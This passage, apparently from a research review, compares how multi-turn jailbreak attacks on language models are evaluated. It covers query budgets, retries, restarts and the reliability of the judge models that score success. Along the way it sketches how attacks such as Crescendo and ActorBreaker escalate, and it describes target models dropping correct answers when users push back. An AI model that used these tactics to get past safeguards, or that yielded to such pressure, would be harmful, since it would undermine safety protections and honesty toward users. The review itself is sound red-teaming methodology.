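It is also unclear whether Zhou and Arel measured the rival attacks under the same conditions as their own. They state that every method used the same attacker model, but their 87.9% for GOAT nearly matches the 88% that Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, report against GPT-4 Turbo with a different attacker. A single test of 100 behaviours, with ten attempts at each, can only produce a whole percentage. Tempest's three figures are whole numbers, but most of those for GOAT and Crescendo are not. The fractions could come from averaging repeated tests or from using another study's figures. If the figures came from Pavlova and colleagues, the comparison also mixes two judges, one built on GPT-4 and the other on Llama 3 70B.

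Both studies cap conversations at five turns. Pavlova and colleagues chose that limit because the smallest target's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, could not hold a longer conversation. They also found that Crescendo needs more turns than GOAT to reach its peak, as expected for an attack that escalates gradually and originally had ten rounds. A low turn limit therefore favours attacks that reach the harmful request quickly.

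### Fifty messages or ten

Zhang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the budget, because they ran the same five attacks under two limits. The larger budget used settings based on the original papers, with up to 50 messages. The smaller one allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows how many points each attack's success rate changed when the budget shrank, by its own judge:

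| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | +5.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −3.2 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | −7.5 | −5.7 | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| Chain of Attack | −12.0 | −35.2 | −13.2 | −20.8 |
| X-Teaming | −16.2 | −24.8 | −20.8 | −31.3 |
| ActorBreaker | −34.0 | −20.1 | −35.9 | −27.0 |

The three attacks that lost most use extra messages to leave a failing line of attack. X-Teaming starts another plan, ActorBreaker switches to another person or thing connected with the topic, and Chain of Attack goes back to earlier turns. Crescendo used its larger allowance mainly to retry refused messages within one conversation, which gained it almost nothing. Yet in its original evaluation, ten fresh runs raised Crescendo's success rate from 56% to 98%. For this attack at least, extra messages help much more in a new conversation than in the current one.

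This supports breadth, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the smaller budget reduced messages, retries and restarts together. A method whose success rate barely changes with the budget isn't necessarily efficient either. Foot-in-the-Door's rate barely changed, and under the ten-message limit it was the highest of the five methods on GPT-5, at 65.4% according to the method's own judge. When three judges had to agree, the rate fell to 7.6%, the lowest of the five.

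These are the success rates with ten messages and three agreeing judges:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

With the smaller budget, Crescendo leads on three targets and X-Teaming leads on GPT-5. With the larger budget and the same three judges, X-Teaming leads on all four. On Llama 3 70B, for example, it leads by 79.3% to 64.8%. So the better attack depends on the number of messages allowed, as it did for the single-turn attacks.

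The top two in the table differ by only 7 to 12 behaviours out of 159, so chance could explain any one of these gaps. Their much larger lead over the other three is more reliable. Both write each message in response to the target's last reply, whereas the other three write theirs in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference.

### Do longer conversations help?

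Pavlova and colleagues found that GOAT's success rate rises with the number of turns, and they conclude that multi-turn attacks beat single prompts. However, they count a conversation as a success if the judge flags any reply in it, so the rate cannot fall as turns are added. Because each turn is another attempt, the rate would rise even if the conversation history had no effect on the target. A test of depth therefore has to account for the extra queries.

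Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, count them. Their system, EMBER, trains a small model by reinforcement learning to write the user's messages, with a reward whenever the target shows the unwanted behaviour. The attacker trains on the cases it will be tested on, at least in one task, so training is itself a search, and its queries to the target count towards the cost. They tested three behaviours:

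- Self-affirmation: the target gives up a correct answer when the user objects.
- Inference memory: the target ignores a preference that the user stated earlier in the conversation.
- Jailbreaking: the target produces one of 574 harmful strings from AdvBench.

The success rate is the share of generated test conversations that trigger the behaviour, so it isn't comparable with an ASR that allows many attempts. These are averages over five open models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters:

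| Task | Attacker writes one turn | Attacker writes two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | 41.8% | 38.7% |
| Inference memory | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 76.8% | 35.0% |

The second turn raised the success rate on all five models for inference memory. On jailbreaking, it cut the average success rate by more than half, and only Mistral 7B showed no loss. The paper's headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% use the better of the two versions for each model. In a separate test on self-affirmation with one to three turns and equal training, both the success rate and the success per query fell with each added turn.

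Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why an attacker may fail to benefit from extra turns. More turns make it harder to determine during training which message earned the reward. Before training, the attacker also tends to ask for the behaviour directly, so it seldom tries an indirect opening that would help in later turns. Both problems come from training the attacker, so they might not affect a search that writes its messages without training. Depth can still help, since a second turn exposed failures that one turn had missed, even where it lowered the success rate.

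In the same study, EMBER needed a few thousand queries per task. An attacker fine-tuned on 140,000 existing conversations needed 10 to 100 times as much data, and its success rate averaged 10% on self-affirmation and 13% on jailbreaking. A tester could reuse that data for other behaviours, which Huang and colleagues think might make the method economical for more than about 100 of them. Ready-made test conversations required no new writing but exposed almost no self-affirmation failures in the newer models.

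EMBER was efficient but produced less varied attacks, because each attacker tended to settle on a single pattern. For self-affirmation, this was an indignant claim that the target had just contradicted itself, which worked 51.6% of the time. The fine-tuned attacker succeeded less often but wrote more varied messages. EMBER attackers that were each trained on a different single example settled on different patterns, so a tester could recover some variety by dividing the queries among several training runs. However, some of those patterns had low success rates across the whole test set.

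### Is a conversation only a way of trying again?

Novikova and colleagues respond to a 2025 paper by Xiaoxue Yang and colleagues, which they summarize as arguing that repeated sampling may explain most of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks. The idea is plausible because a target's replies vary. A ten-turn attack with retries can draw 20 replies, while a single-turn test often draws one. If the single-turn attack also had 20 tries, much of the difference in success rates might disappear.

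They offer three replies. The first is that R³ beat its rivals at equal budgets, with every run of every method capped at 20 queries. On HarmBench, a single run of R³ even beat the best rival's five runs on some targets:

| Target | R³, one run (up to 20 queries) | Best rival, five runs (up to 100 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.8% | 13.3% |

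The paper claims this result for four of six targets in its discussion, but its full results support it only for these three. On the other three targets, the two Claude models and Llama 3 8B, five runs of the best rival did better than one run of R³.

In their second reply, they accept part of the argument, agreeing that about half of R³'s queries are retries of rejected messages. Their third reply is that versions of R³ with the same number of retries had different success rates depending on what the attacker remembered. If each retry were just another draw from the same distribution, memory would make no difference.

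The third reply is the strongest, since it shows that an attacker can use a failure to choose a better next message. But none of the three addresses the main claim, because the rival methods are all multi-turn attacks too. R³'s lead shows that it uses queries better than they do, but it doesn't show that a conversation is better than the same number of separate messages. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with single-turn attacks at a matched budget to future work. The lead may also be inflated, because the rival methods did much worse than in other studies, as Crescendo's results showed earlier.

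Single-turn attacks can reach high success rates with repeated attempts. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, Jailbreak-R1, a trained attacker that rewrites a request as a single prompt, succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini on 83.7% of HarmBench behaviours with 20 attempts and 93.3% with 50. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming, with up to 50 messages, reached 72.6% against GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' three-judge test. The targets and judges differ, so these figures don't show that single prompts are better. But since repeated single prompts can also succeed often within 50 queries, a high success rate at that budget isn't enough to prove that the conversation matters in a multi-turn attack.

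Some evidence suggests that earlier turns affect whether the target complies. In the Crescendo team's experiment on LLaMA-2 70b, one harmless exchange made the target far more likely to comply with the next request, whereas resampling only gives more tries at the same probability. But the experiment was a single example on an old model.

With a fixed number of queries, the evidence favours several conversations over one long one with many retries. It doesn't show how long each conversation should be. Two-turn conversations were better than one-turn conversations at exposing forgotten preferences but much worse at producing harmful strings. The GOAT and Tempest tests were capped at five turns because of an old model's limits, not because of any finding about depth.

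### What a success rate needs beside it

Novikova and colleagues recommend that reports of multi-turn tests state the query budget, the backtracking rules and the judge. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers should keep the judge the same in direct comparisons and check a new judge against existing ones. The results above suggest a longer list:

- Queries: the maximum and the average per behaviour, with failed searches, deleted exchanges and any separate success checks included. Calls to the attacker and judge should have their own count. Pavlova and colleagues note that GOAT makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo, because it runs no judge during the conversation.
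- Turns: the most a conversation can have, and whether the search can end sooner.
- Retries: how many the search allows, and whether each one uses up a turn.
- Restarts: the number of runs, what the attacker remembers between them, and the success rate after one run as well as after all of them.
- Width: the branching factor, the beam width and the rule for choosing which branches to keep.
- Judge: the model, its instructions, the score that counts as a success, and whether the same judge guided the search.
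- Coverage: how many distinct strategies succeeded, compared at equal numbers of successes.

The judge's temperature and the number of times it scores each success also belong on the list. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo against five open models, with two sizes of Llama Guard as judges. Requiring the judge to flag an attack ten times out of ten, rather than once, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

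The drop came entirely from randomness in the judge. At a judge temperature of 0, requiring one verdict or ten gave the same success rate. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's success rate was 86% at a temperature of 0 and 32% at a temperature of 1. The ten-verdict rule also makes errors, because a judge that recognises a real violation 95% of the time would flag it ten times in a row only 60% of the time.

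The search's stopping rule also had a large effect. Requiring ten successes in a row before accepting a prompt, instead of one, raised the success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. Each repeat sends the prompt to the target again, so the more reliable prompts took more queries to find. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, with five runs of each attack, so these effect sizes are uncertain. PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N ranked in the same order under both counting rules.

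In Zhang and colleagues' smaller-budget test, X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-4o on 95 of 159 HarmBench behaviours (59.8%). Each behaviour got a single run of at most ten messages, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts, and a success counted only if all three judges agreed. These conditions are specific enough that another tester could run a different attack under them and compare the two. But the reported figure doesn't include the average number of queries or a count of strategies, so a developer cannot tell whether the 95 successes exploited one weakness or 20.
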